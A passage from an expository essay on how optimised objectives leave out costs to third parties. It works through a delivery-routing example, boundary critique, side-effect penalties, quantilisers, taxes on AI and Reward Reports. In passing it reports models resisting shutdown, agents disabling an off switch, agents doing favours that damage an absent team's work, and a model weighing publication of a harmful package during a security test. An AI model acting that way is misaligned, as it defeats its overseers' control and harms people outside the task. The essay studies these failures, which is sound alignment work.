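| | 11. How can they challenge the firm's assumptions? | By emailing the firm | By appealing to someone the firm doesn't employ |
| | 12. Whose outlook prevails, and how do people reconcile it with others? | The firm's: streets are for traffic | Streets are also for living in, and a public meeting settles conflicts |

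Answer 3 changes the objective directly. When G − H replaces G, the agent cuts the share of trips through residential streets from x = 1 to x = 0.5. Answer 1 gives the reason for the change, and answer 10 could add more people's costs to H.

Answers 7 and 8 determine whether the change has any effect. If the engineers estimate the residents' cost at 37.5% of its true size or less, the agent still sends every van past their homes. The firm could therefore sincerely name the residents as beneficiaries without rerouting any vans. Ulrich argues that including something without taking proper account of it in effect excludes it, and at estimates this low that is literally true of the residents' cost.

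Answer 12 affects how much weight the residents' cost gets. Suppose the public meeting decides to count it double because most residents gain nothing from the short cuts. The objective becomes 100x − 180x², which is highest at x ≈ 0.28. Better noise data would not show whether 0.28 or 0.5 is right.

Answers 5 and 6 change what the agent does but not its objective. G rises until x = 1, so an agent that maximises G under a cap of 0.5 will choose x = 0.5. Answers 4, 9 and 11 don't change the current objective either, but they affect who would notice a mistake in it and who could correct it. A new statement of purpose (answer 2) has no effect while G remains the measure of success.

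### Aligned enough, for whom and at what cost

Disputes over AI raise many of the same questions. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) starts from the economics of delegation, in which a principal gives a task to an agent. He argues that AI systems can be misaligned along three axes. On the objectives axis, the formal objective differs from what people want. On the information axis, people can't see or check what the system does. On the principals axis, people want different things, so a system that serves some of them fails others.

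Improving an objective on one axis may not help on the others and can make them worse. For instance, including more people's interests makes an objective harder to specify. To show how the axes interact, LaCroix uses the example of software that predicts crime from arrest records. The records partly reflect where police already patrol, so the software sends more officers to the same neighbourhoods, where they make more arrests. Residents there have the least opportunity to correct it.

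The axes correspond roughly to Ulrich's groups, although LaCroix reaches them from economics. The objectives axis covers what the plan is for and how people measure success, the information axis covers knowledge, and the principals axis covers whose interests count and who has authority.

LaCroix counts two groups of people as principals: "shareholders", who build, sell, regulate or use a system, and "stakeholders", whom it affects. Economists use the term only for people who delegate, which excludes Leonia's residents, who delegated nothing to Waze. LaCroix's wider definition lets him call a system misaligned even when it does exactly what its operator wants, a case that Korinek and Balwit describe as direct alignment without social alignment.

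He therefore wants people to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost, rather than simply whether it is aligned. At x = 0.5, the delivery firm gains 45 a day, which is 35 less than its maximum at x = 1, and the residents bear a cost of 20. The system may then be aligned enough for residents who compare that 20 with the 80 they bore before, but not for those who remember the street without vans.

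LaCroix also argues that nobody can measure how misaligned a system with a complex objective is, because anyone who could would be able to use that knowledge to write a better objective. He wants people to decide about such systems by weighing the possible harms and benefits under uncertainty. That advice is sensible, but the claim about measurement is too strong if it rules out partial comparisons. The firm can tell that fewer vans at night would disturb residents less, even though it can't list everything they care about.

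His claim that a model can't distinguish its proxy from the task the proxy stands for also looks out of date. During its security test, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a harmful package on the real internet was surely not the intended solution. His argument about principals doesn't depend on this claim, since a model that understood its operator perfectly could still neglect everyone else.

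LaCroix expects alignment to get harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. He offers this as a structural claim, not a theorem. His example of an easier case is AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. It has a clear target, and few people have a direct stake in it.

### When an objective needs a number for a vague word

Suppose the town tells the delivery firm to keep residential streets quiet. A street is quiet with one van an hour and noisy with a hundred, but no single extra van makes it noisy. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) connects three philosophical views of vagueness with common approaches to AI safety. The table applies the three views to "quiet".

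| View | What it implies about "quiet" | Matching approach in AI | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | An exact limit exists, but people don't know it | Learn preferences from people's behaviour | Behaviour can be hard to observe without intrusive surveillance |
| Ontic incomparabilism | No fact makes one limit better than another | Let people refuse the system | Refusal alone may not lead to a fairer system |
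| Semantic indeterminism | The limit is whatever a community agrees on | Adjust the system to meet a definition of fairness | Communities differ, so somebody still has to choose |

Dobbe and colleagues argue that mathematics can't resolve the vagueness by itself, because people also disagree about what the mathematics should represent. They adapt the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of a hard choice, in which two options matter about equally but differ so much in kind that neither is better, but they aren't equally good either. Choosing between quiet evenings and faster deliveries of medicine might be a hard choice. The routing example avoids this difficulty by measuring both G and H in money.

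"Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence" identifies hard choices at every stage of building a system. At the start, developers have to include enough people for the result to be legitimate while still reaching a decision. Later they choose what the model can represent and how to test it. Once the system is in use, people need either exit (a way to leave it) or voice (a way to change it). People who bear an externality depend mostly on voice, because exit is harder for them. A resident who wants to escape a delivery firm's vans has to move house, whereas a dissatisfied customer can use another firm.

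This is why Dobbe and colleagues want developers to set up channels for dissent and to keep open the option of not building the system. Their framework is conceptual, and they don't test it on a real project. It also covers only part of the problem, since many omissions involve no hard choice. For example, nobody at the delivery firm would object to adding tyre wear to G after seeing the bill for replacement tyres.

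### Burdens on the other side of a border

Cederlöf and Hornborg use an oil refinery at Lysekil in Sweden to make the political case against LCA boundaries. The oil company Preem planned an expansion that would have doubled the refinery's yearly carbon emissions to 3.4 million tons, or 17% of Sweden's industrial emissions. Environmental activists protested because Sweden aims to reach net zero by 2045. Preem dropped the plan in 2020, citing weak demand during the pandemic.

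The 17% figure depends on drawing the boundary around Sweden. For the peninsula where the refinery stands, the share would be close to 100%, and for a neighbouring area of the same size it would be zero. If Preem had built the extra capacity across the border, Sweden's statistics would have looked better, but the refinery would have emitted just as much.

Cederlöf and Hornborg conclude that drawing a boundary is a political act, which can benefit some people by hiding the burdens that fall elsewhere. The refinery case is less one-sided, because the protesters also drew a narrow boundary. They counted emissions from the refinery but not from the cars and trucks that would burn its fuel.

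Cederlöf and Hornborg's comparison of farming methods shows how a boundary can change which option looks more productive. Industrial farms produce more food per hectare. Agroecological farms, which use methods such as composting and crop rotation, produce more per unit of energy, especially when counting the energy used to make fertiliser and other supplies. Cederlöf and Hornborg therefore consider agroecology more productive within global boundaries.

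That conclusion also depends on measuring productivity by energy. In the dispute over corn ethanol, Searchinger and colleagues estimated large emissions from farmers clearing land to replace lost food. Similarly, a global account that included forest cleared to make up for lower yields could favour the industrial farm. As Ulrich's triangle suggests, we still have to decide what to value after widening the boundary.

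### The questions in practice

Martin Reynolds used the twelve questions to evaluate three rural planning projects in Botswana, all of which claimed to involve local people. He first gave his own "ought" answers, naming the rural poor, future generations and non-human nature as beneficiaries, and the people who shared the land as decision-makers. He then compared the projects with this ideal.

Under question 9 he listed false guarantees of success: relying only on statistics, only on well-run discussions or only on the loudest group. A high benchmark score would be a similarly false guarantee for an AI system if the benchmark left out the people the system harmed.

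In *Systemic Intervention*, Midgley (2000) applies boundary critique to housing for older people, disaster planning and keeping mentally ill offenders out of custody.

Ulrich and Reynolds also took part in ECOSENSUS, a digital project that ran in Guyana from 2005 to 2007. The Makushi people's region there is under pressure from the government and foreign companies that want its timber, gold and fish. Mapping software had mostly dealt with scientific and technical matters and left out people's social and economic concerns. The project explored how the twelve questions could shape computer tools to let scattered communities take part in planning. These tools were meant to support people's decisions, so the project is only indirect evidence of how the questions would work on an AI system that acts on its own objective.

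The wording of Ulrich's boundary questions can make them hard to use. In a comment on his 2022 post *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics*, a master's student reported that the people she interviewed liked the idea behind the questions, but she found them wordy and inaccessible to the people who most need to challenge experts. Ulrich replied that the questions are as long as they need to be, and that most people can use a short version once they understand the purpose. He would like every school to teach boundary critique. Until schools do, the student's criticism remains valid, because a method meant to give lay people equal standing shouldn't need an expert to explain it.

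### Objections and replies

Boundary critique has no natural stopping point. Anyone can question the answers to the twelve questions, and Ulrich admits that choosing whom to consult is itself a boundary judgement. He replies that no justification is complete, so people should judge a plan by how openly its planners deal with its gaps. Once the gaps are visible, choosing a boundary is a matter of legitimacy, and people have to make the choice through a democratic process.

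This gives a reason to stop, but it doesn't determine when to stop. The delay also causes losses if the optimiser keeps running. If the delivery agent stays at x = 1 during a 100-day consultation, the net loss compared with x = 0.5 is 2,500. A temporary cap would prevent that loss, but someone would have to impose it before the consultation had reached any conclusions.

People in power may ignore the questions. For this situation, Ulrich designed a use of boundary critique in which the people affected take their questions to a wider public and show that a supposedly objective plan rests on undeclared assumptions. When a reader of his post asked about parties who lose nothing by refusing to take part, he conceded that they tend to respond only to the prospect of a loss, but added that such pressure also needs a legitimate basis.

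Systems Thinking Alliance's *Critical systems heuristics* reports that in case studies the method's success often depended on a public sphere strong enough to overcome existing power. Midgley warns that boundary critique alone may produce interesting analysis but no change, and he combines it with methods for planning and action. The delivery firm gains 35 a day by leaving the residents out, so a good question at a public meeting may not be enough to make the firm include them.

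Some of the people affected can't ask anything, as they may be too young, far away or not yet born. Question 10 is who speaks for them, and Ulrich and Reynolds also ask on what basis anyone claims to do so. The second question matters because an unborn person can't dismiss a bad representative. Midgley's work with street children shows that planners can sometimes consult people whom others assume to be incapable. The children on the delivery route could take part in the same way, but anyone who speaks for the people living there in fifty years will have to guess their interests.

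Dobbe and colleagues cite concerns that organisations increasingly adopt participatory design in name only. They want democratic oversight strong enough to make developers respond. LaCroix considers the proposal that a system can count as aligned if everyone accepts the process that set its objective. He argues that a fair process may reduce conflict over authority. But people can still choose a bad proxy or lack the information to check it, he says, and those with more power and expertise will have more influence.

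Question 4 helps identify an empty consultation, because Ulrich defines the decision-maker as whoever can change the measure of success. If the delivery firm holds three meetings with residents and records every complaint, but no complaint could lead it to change G or accept a cap on x, the residents have had no part in the decision.

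## Ways to bring excluded costs into the objective

Suppose the delivery firm agrees to the residents' demand that its routing agent take account of them. Someone still has to turn that agreement into something the agent responds to. The town could charge for trips through residential streets or limit their number. The firm's engineers could penalise side effects in general, keep revising the objective, or make the agent optimise less hard.

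### A charge or a limit

Say the town charges the firm p for each unit of x, the share of trips through residential streets, and the firm adds the charge to the agent's objective. The agent then maximises

100x − 20x² − px,

so for any charge up to 100 it chooses x = (100 − p)/40, or 1 if that is lower.

| Charge, p | Agent's choice, x | Net total for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 |
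| 70 | 0.75 | 18.75 |
| 80 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 90 | 0.25 | 18.75 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

A charge of 40 changes nothing on the streets, because even the last trip earns the firm more than 40 per unit. The town collects 40 a day, and the residents benefit only if it passes the money on to them.

The best charge is 80 because, at x = 0.5, one more trip adds harm at a rate of 80 per unit of x. This rate is higher than the average because each trip disturbs people more than the one before. At x = 0.5, the firm pays 40 a day for damage worth 20. A charge equal to the damage, 80x², would lead to the same choice and collect only 20.

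The town could instead limit x to 0.5, and the agent would set x to exactly 0.5. A small error in the limit matters much less than a small error in the charge. A charge an eighth too low (70) cuts the net total from 25 to 18.75, while a limit an eighth too high (0.5625) cuts it only to 24.6.

Whether a charge and a limit give different results also depends on what the town misjudges. If it underestimates the residents' cost as 60x², it will set either a charge of 75 or a limit of 0.625, and the agent will choose x = 0.625 in both cases. The results differ if the town misjudges the firm's gain. Suppose that gain is really 110x − 20x², which moves the best choice to x = 0.55. Under the old limit of 0.5, the net total is 30, just 0.25 below the best possible. Under the old charge of 80, the agent chooses x = 0.75, and the net total is 4 below the best possible.

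The charge does worse because the harm from each extra trip rises four times as fast as the firm's gain from it falls. A slightly wrong charge moves the agent a long way, into the range where harm climbs steeply. If every trip did the same harm, so that the residents' cost was 80x, the charge would be better because it would be right whatever the firm's gain was, while the limit of 0.5 would lose 1.25 in the same situation. Economists have long compared the two approaches. Nokhiz and colleagues cite Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) on limits of this kind.

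### Penalising side effects nobody has listed

Both the charge and the limit require someone to have noticed the vans. Some researchers have looked for a penalty that covers side effects without a list of them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from an agent that has to cross a room quickly and would break a vase on the shortest path. A ban on irreversible changes would save the vase, but it would also stop an agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette. They therefore subtract a penalty from the task reward r:

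r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

Here s is the state of the world, a is the agent's action, s′ is a baseline state, and d measures how far the world has moved from that baseline. The weight β should be high enough that the agent won't break a vase to save a second, but low enough that it will still break eggs to make an omelette.

The obvious baseline for a side-effect penalty is the world's starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, the starting state can no longer be restored, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty.

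Another baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer then gets the sushi, but the agent fails a second test, in which it earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would carry it to destruction. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

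The third option, stepwise inaction, compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalised for each change only once, so it gains nothing by undoing the rescue. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a belt, the method also has to simulate what happens next. It still depends on what "doing nothing" means. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash that would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so an agent that spilled the coffee would not be penalised.

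### Measuring how much has changed

If d only measures whether the agent can get back to the baseline, every irreversible act gets the maximum penalty, and breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all N possible states y:

d = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where R(s; y) is how easily the agent can reach y from s. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't.

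In a room where the only thing that can change is which vases are broken, breaking one vase makes half of all states unreachable, namely those in which it is intact, so d = 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75 and breaking ten gives 0.999. The penalty for breaking a hundred vases is higher than the penalty for breaking one, but less than twice as high. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps using human feedback, which would bring back some of the work the penalty was meant to avoid.

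Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a related measure in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). It uses a set of M auxiliary objectives and compares how well the agent could do on each:

d = (1/M) Σ |V(s′) − V(s)|,

where V is the best score the agent could get on that objective from the given state. The idea is that designers often get the reward wrong and need to correct it later. An agent that has kept its ability to pursue many objectives has probably kept its ability to pursue the right one. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), even randomly generated auxiliary objectives made agents cautious while they still did their task.

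Krakovna and colleagues compared the combinations in small grid worlds, including one where the agent has to push a box out of its way without trapping it in a corner.

| Test | Unwanted behaviour | Penalties that produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Taking the dish from the customer | Relative reachability and attainable utility, with the starting state as baseline |
| Vase | Putting the rescued vase back on the belt | Most penalties with the inaction baseline |
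| Box | Pushing the box into a corner | Plain unreachability, with every baseline |

Relative reachability and attainable utility both passed all three tests with the stepwise baseline. But for each penalty, the researchers picked the β that gave the best results on a hidden score representing what the designer really wanted, and nobody has that score outside a test. The exact version of relative reachability also compares all pairs of states, which isn't feasible in anything much larger than a grid world.

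In another test, the agent could disable an off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losing options disabled the switch, while those penalised for any change left it alone. However, penalising every change also discourages beneficial ones.

### Whose options the penalty protects

Both measures describe what the agent can still do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation therefore protects the agent's own options, which may differ from those of the people it affects. In the delivery firm example, the agent can send all the vans along the main roads tomorrow, however many pass the houses tonight. It keeps all its options, so the penalty could be close to zero even though the residents lose a night's sleep.

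*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* lets the agent pursue its objective only within a constraint on harm to the recipients. It contrasts this with an earlier method by Saisubramanian and colleagues, which puts the task first and reduces side effects only as far as it can without exceeding an allowed loss of performance. With the first method, the delivery firm would slow deliveries as much as needed to keep the street tolerable, while the earlier method would stop reducing noise once deliveries became too slow.

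The choice of baseline has survived in newer work. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts stepwise inaction and penalises only negative effects. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the reward at

outcome − β × harm rate,

and measures the harm rate against a reference action. In medicine, for example, surgery may leave some early-stage patients worse off than a less invasive treatment would. This counts harm to a person directly, but someone has to choose the reference. If the delivery firm used last year's plan, in which the vans already filled the residential streets, the agent could carry on without a penalty.

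Another problem is how to set the weight. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation by adjusting the weight while the system runs, and guarantees a bound on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This is better than tuning the weight against a hidden score. Someone presumably still has to recognise an outcome as undesirable, so harm that residents never report wouldn't raise the weight.

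According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers working on language-model agents have mostly considered side effects when evaluating models and seldom when training them. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) gives some evidence of how a penalty affects such agents. The agents did favours for one another, and some of these, called trap favours, could damage the work of an absent team. With a penalty for harming that team, the share of trap favours that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also did fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, and the success rate of the agents who asked for favours fell by seven percentage points too.

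The alternative was to tell the agents which downstream errors their earlier edits had caused. The results suggest that this helped them keep doing favours, but more safely. This kind of feedback works for software because automatic tests can detect the damage. The delivery firm would need something similar on the streets, such as noise meters.

### Revising the objective as it runs

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimising a fixed incomplete objective drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. One remedy they considered is to make the robot hold the omitted attributes constant. Any rise in the objective is then a real gain, provided that it values the counted attributes as the person does. But this constraint can prevent all improvement. In their recommender system example, revenue and engagement quality start at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, which already reaches the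 limit on attention. If diversity and well-being can't fall, revenue and engagement quality can't both rise, and utility stays at 16 when 20 is possible.

The other solution is to let the person replace the objective at regular intervals. In the worst case this is useless, because a robot could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone reacted. The only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for a counted one. At each update, the person counts the attributes with the highest sensitivity (the utility gained per unit of resources). As long as the robot makes only small changes between updates, a higher score then guarantees higher utility. Utility stops improving once the most sensitive omitted attribute is as sensitive as the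 counted ones.

Combining both ideas leads all the way to the best state. Each time, the person counts only the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot holds the rest constant. Here is the recommender, if each round runs until the score stops rising:

| Round | Attributes counted | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
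| 1 | Revenue and well-being | 5 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 18 |
| 2 | Engagement quality and diversity | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The objective never includes more than two attributes at once, but it does far better than the fixed pair of revenue and engagement quality, which ended at 14.14.

Neth doubts that anyone could use this method in practice. Every attribute may need to be in the objective at some point, so someone has to be able to measure all of them, and people use proxies because they can't. Working out sensitivities also requires measuring true utility, and the robot has to hold constant things that may be impossible to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that each half of the method would be hard to implement, and that the robot must not interfere with people changing its objective.

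The result offers even less protection against externalities, because the person who updates the objective in the model cares about all the attributes. If the delivery firm updates the objective and doesn't care about quiet, it will never include quiet in it.

### Stopping early and aiming lower

Neth prefers a less demanding approach he calls "chill optimization". People choose the best proxy they can, let the system optimise it, and stop when things start to get worse. Then they try to build a better proxy. They only need to know whether utility is rising or falling, not measure it. If the routing agent started at x = 0 and gradually sent more vans through the residential streets, the net total would rise until x = 0.5. Someone who could tell when it began to fall would stop there. The firm's accounts wouldn't reveal that point, because the firm's own gain keeps growing until x = 1.

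Neth considers this plausible for public policy and for AI, with several reservations. The damage may appear late, as when residents put up with noise for months before moving away. Things can also get worse for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, and people might then stop a system that was helping. The approach also requires an AI system to let people switch it off. Neth cites some evidence that language models resist this, though he says it is unclear how much of that is role-play.

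He also rejects skipping the proxy and requiring only that an AI system have consistent preferences, for example by never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A all at once. A system can meet that standard and still prefer terrible outcomes.

A quantiliser limits optimisation from the start. As Cross and colleagues describe Jessica Taylor's 2016 proposal, the system picks an action from the top fraction q of those available instead of taking the best one. Suppose the routing agent treats every value of x from 0 to 1 as equally likely and picks at random from the tenth with the highest gain for the firm. It then chooses an x between 0.9 and 1, and the net total averages 4.7. This is only slightly better than 0 because nearly all the plans that score well for the firm are bad for the residents.

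The starting list matters more than the fraction. Suppose the agent picks instead from plans that human dispatchers have used, which cost the residents 0.008 a day on average. Choosing from the top tenth makes any of those plans at most ten times as likely as before, so the expected cost can't exceed 0.08 a day. This limit holds even if nobody knows what the cost consists of. However, the protection depends on the old plans having done little harm, and the firm gives up any gains from untried plans.

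Cross and colleagues recommend designs like this partly because they might be easier to redirect when people discover an error in the objective. Krakovna and colleagues agree that quantilisers can help prevent side effects, but note that quantilisers provide no way to measure those effects.

### Where to count a cost

Some of the remedies so far change the agent's objective, and others change the rules around it. Nokhiz and colleagues organise the points where remedies can act into four layers, each with its own quantity to minimise. The last column of the table applies the layers to the delivery firm.

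| Layer | Quantity to minimise | At the delivery firm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Own costs + γ × harm to others − δ × benefit to others | Engineers subtract noise from the agent's score |
| Regulatory | The physical total + taxes − subsidies, within legal limits | The town charges for trips or limits x |
| Supervisory | Squared distance from a target + η × harm − θ × benefit | Staff check noise meters and correct the weights |
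| Strategic | α × the regulatory total + β × long-term goals + γ × everyone's goals | Managers consider replacing the vans with cargo bikes |

Nokhiz and colleagues suggest choosing a layer according to why the cost was missing. In the water-cooler case, management didn't know that the conversations mattered, so the researchers put the correction in the supervisory layer, where monitoring can show that productivity is drifting off target. For each pair of employees, the revised objective adds a cost if they have different time slots and subtracts a benefit if they share one.

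For a hiring program trained on biased records, the proposed fix is at the regulatory layer. The program must select candidates so that every group's hiring rate is at least 80% of the highest group's, as in a US guideline for detecting discrimination. For a company that boosts quarterly sales with aggressive discounts, the proposed fix is at the strategic layer and adds a measure of welfare that covers the company, its customers and the harm to others over time.

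Causes and layers don't match as closely as these cases suggest. For example, monitoring would also reveal a biased hiring program, and a rule could protect coffee breaks. Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that people may classify the same case differently, that it is difficult to find everyone affected, and that the framework doesn't resolve conflicts between values. The three cases are illustrations and aren't supported by data.

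The water-cooler correction also includes less than it appears to. The employees wanted company and good relationships, but the new objective values their conversations only for their contribution to productivity. It would still assign no value to a chat that made two people happier but produced no ideas.

Using several layers at once can count the same cost twice. Suppose the firm's engineers subtract the residents' cost from the agent's score, and the town, unaware of this, charges 80 per unit of x. The agent then maximises 100x − 100x² − 80x and chooses x = 0.1. The net total is 9, instead of the 25 that either correction alone would have produced. The regulatory total already includes the physical one, so its tax should cover only the harm that the physical layer leaves out.

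### Taxing AI from outside

A government can charge for a cost without seeing an AI system's objective. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) argues for such a tax because it gives companies a reason to do less harm, raises money for the people harmed, and can pay for the experts and audits that other AI rules need. Tax authorities already have the power to collect and inspect. In the United States, Congress can also pass tax laws with a simple majority, whereas most other bills need a larger one to overcome a filibuster.

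A tax falls on a company, so it changes what an AI system does only if someone at the company responds to it. Faivre and Cen describe how a developer facing a tax on AI's electricity use might make its models write shorter answers, switch part of the work to more efficient programs, or raise prices. Higher prices can also reduce the harm, because customers then use less.

What the government taxes determines what companies change. For the water and power that data centres use, Faivre and Cen compare several options:

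| What is taxed | What it misses or encourages |
|---|---|
| Use of AI models, per token (a small chunk of text) | Misses most of the training of new models |
| Purchases of computing time | Encourages large companies to build their own data centres |
| Electricity and water at data centres | Covers training and use, but AI companies feel it only through higher bills |

A tax on electricity can be based on the amount used, which rewards efficiency, or on the capacity reserved, which rewards steady demand. The choice matters because neighbours may have to pay for power stations that a data centre asked for and didn't need. Ohio's electricity tariff addresses this by making large data centres pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

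Measurement is the main difficulty. A meter shows how much electricity a building uses, but not how much of it went to AI. Metered use also doesn't measure harm, because a litre of water matters more in a dry region than in a wet one. Faivre and Cen warn that a uniform tax can therefore set the wrong price. The same problem would arise if the delivery firm worked in a second town where the residents' cost was only 20x². The best choice there is x = 1, with a net total of 60. If that town copied the charge of 80, the agent would choose x = 0.5 and the net total would fall to 40.

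An AI tax could also double count costs by charging for data centre emissions that a carbon tax already covers. Faivre and Cen want AI taxes to cover only what existing environmental taxes leave out, such as the effect on local water supplies.

Companies can also move their computing to a place without the tax, lobby for exemptions, or pay and carry on. If the tax equals the harm, carrying on can be the right result, as it is for half the vans at x = 0.5. But governments rarely know the harm that precisely, and the people affected may not get the money. Faivre and Cen conclude that the case is strongest for narrow taxes aimed at specific harms, alongside other rules. Their argument seems stronger for electricity and water than for misinformation, which has no obvious quantity to measure.

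### What a wider objective costs

Each cost added to an objective needs an estimate, and later estimates tend to be rougher because designers usually start with what they can measure. A rough estimate is often still worth including. If the residents' cost is really 80x², any overestimate, however large, gives a better total than leaving the cost out. The agent would keep some vans off the residential streets, and even keeping them all off is no worse than sending them all through. But if the true cost is only 8x² and the firm enters 80x², the agent chooses x = 0.5 and the net total is 43, compared with 72 if the firm had left the cost out. Filling a small gap with a large overestimate can therefore do more harm than leaving it, as can happen with industry averages in life cycle assessment.

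Each added cost also needs a weight, and the weights interact. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a language model that lost points for echoing its prompt, repeating itself and several other faults. Each penalty looked reasonable, but together they outweighed the reward for doing the task. The model learned to avoid anything creative and fell back on echoing simple text, one of the faults the penalties were supposed to prevent. The developers had to cut the penalties sharply. Even without such a collapse, the restaurant agent described by Cross and colleagues shows that an agent can completely sacrifice one thing people care about when its objective includes all of them.

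Some people object to including certain harms in the objective at all. Faivre and Cen give discrimination and loss of privacy as examples. One reason for the objection is that no feasible payment may come close to the victim's loss. Another is that pricing a violation implies that some amount of it is acceptable, and a company can then weigh it against profit like any other expense.

A limit or a ban fits such harms better, but it still involves trade-offs. Limiting x to 0.5 costs the firm 35 a day, so whoever sets the limit must weigh the firm's gain against the residents' quiet. The hiring rule also allows a gap of up to 20% between groups. But a firm with more to gain can't pay to exceed a limit, as the delivery firm could under the charge of 80 when its gain was 110x − 20x².

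## How a boundary choice could be audited

Before a town can set a sensible charge or limit, someone has to find out what the delivery firm's objective omits and how much that matters. Environmental analysts already have a routine for checking boundaries, partly because a company that pays for a life cycle assessment (LCA) often wants to advertise the result.

### How analysts check an LCA

ISO 14044 requires the analyst to begin with a written goal and scope. The goal states why the client wants the study, who will read it and whether the client plans to publish a comparison. The scope sets the functional unit, the system boundary and the allocation method. The analyst can revise the scope as data come in, but has to give reasons for every revision and every omission.

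The analyst makes three checks before drawing conclusions. The completeness check is whether the data needed for the conclusions are available. For the sensitivity check, the analyst changes an assumption to see whether the result holds. The consistency check is whether both products were treated the same way.

The earlier comparison of two bottles could pass all three checks. The analyst had data for everything inside the boundary and used the same cut-off for both bottles. For the sensitivity check, the analyst might follow each supply chain one step further, which gives 9.38 for Bottle A and 8.20 for Bottle B. B still looks cleaner, although its true total is higher. The ranking reverses only when the analyst goes three steps beyond the original boundary, where A totals 9.84 and B totals 9.86.

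If a company wants to claim publicly that its product is better than a competitor's, ISO also requires a critical review by a panel, normally of at least three people. The company picks an independent expert as chair, and the chair picks the other reviewers, who may include competitors, government agencies or campaign groups. They check that the methods are valid, that the data suit the purpose and that the conclusions respect the study's limits. But under ISO 14040, reviewers can't verify the goal the company chose or how it uses the results. A panel reviewing a study of fuel use per parcel could approve the fuel figures without asking about noise.

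Product category rules, such as those for construction products, fix the functional unit, boundary, cut-offs and allocation in advance for a whole group of products, so manufacturers can't each choose the ones that make their own product look best. But if the rules leave out an impact, every study that follows them will too, and comparing the studies won't reveal the omission.

The published estimates for corn ethanol, some well below gasoline's emissions and one nearly double them, show how much disagreement can remain after peer review. Academic peer review is different from an ISO panel, so the estimates are only indirect evidence about critical review, but they are better evidence about category rules. A rule that fixed how to divide the burden would have removed the spread among Wang and colleagues' four results, though it wouldn't have settled how much carbon American soils lose when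 farmers plough them.

### Writing down what a system optimises

The nearest equivalent of a written goal and scope for AI is the Reward Report. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) divides a machine-learning task into data, a model and an optimisation problem. Researchers had already proposed datasheets for the data and model cards for the model. A Reward Report would cover what the system optimises, and developers would write it in advance so that others could discuss the choice. It would record how the designers meant the system to perform as well as how it demonstrably performs. Gilbert, who suggested the proxies for self-driving fleets, developed the idea with colleagues in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

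If the delivery firm had published a Reward Report, residents could have learned before any vans arrived that the routing agent maximises G. They might not have learned that this was a problem, because the firm's engineers could not have written about noise if they had never thought about it.

### Defects that leave no error message

A document can also describe a reward that the software doesn't compute. In *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026) audited a simulation in which five programs assign electric cars to charging stations in the Moroccan cities of Rabat and Tangier. The simulation ran normally and produced plausible results, but they found five defects in it. They counted a defect as confirmed only after stating what the code should have done, tracing the failure to specific code, reproducing it and adding a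 test to stop it from returning.

| Defect | What the code did | What the audit showed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared random numbers | Let a program's own use of random numbers change when stations broke down | Breakdowns differed in all 28 matched pairs of runs, but fixing this didn't detectably change the conclusion of an earlier experiment |
| Misplaced limit | Capped the reward even in a version meant to run without the cap | Effect on results not measured |
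| Double scaling | Divided the length of a detour twice | Detours counted for at most about 0.0001 of the intended amount; effect on results not measured |
| Repeated counting | Counted a rejected car again every second | One program recorded 9,402 rejections per episode, with only 75 cars |
| Missing inputs | Left four facts about station power out of what two of the programs could see | Versions with and without them chose differently about 16% of the time, with no statistically significant effect on results |

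The double scaling in effect put detours outside the objective's boundary by accident. The designers had decided to count detours, so a 5 km detour in Rabat should have counted for 0.5. The code instead divided the distance by 6,500 metres and then by 10,000, which left less than 0.0001. The other terms in the reward had weights between 1.5 and 5, so the detour had almost no effect. Anyone who read the reward's description would have thought it was included. The error affected only the reward at the end of charging, and only in the two programs that used neural networks. The reward during the journey used the correct distance. A simpler learning program counted detours in full, so the comparison was between programs with different objectives.

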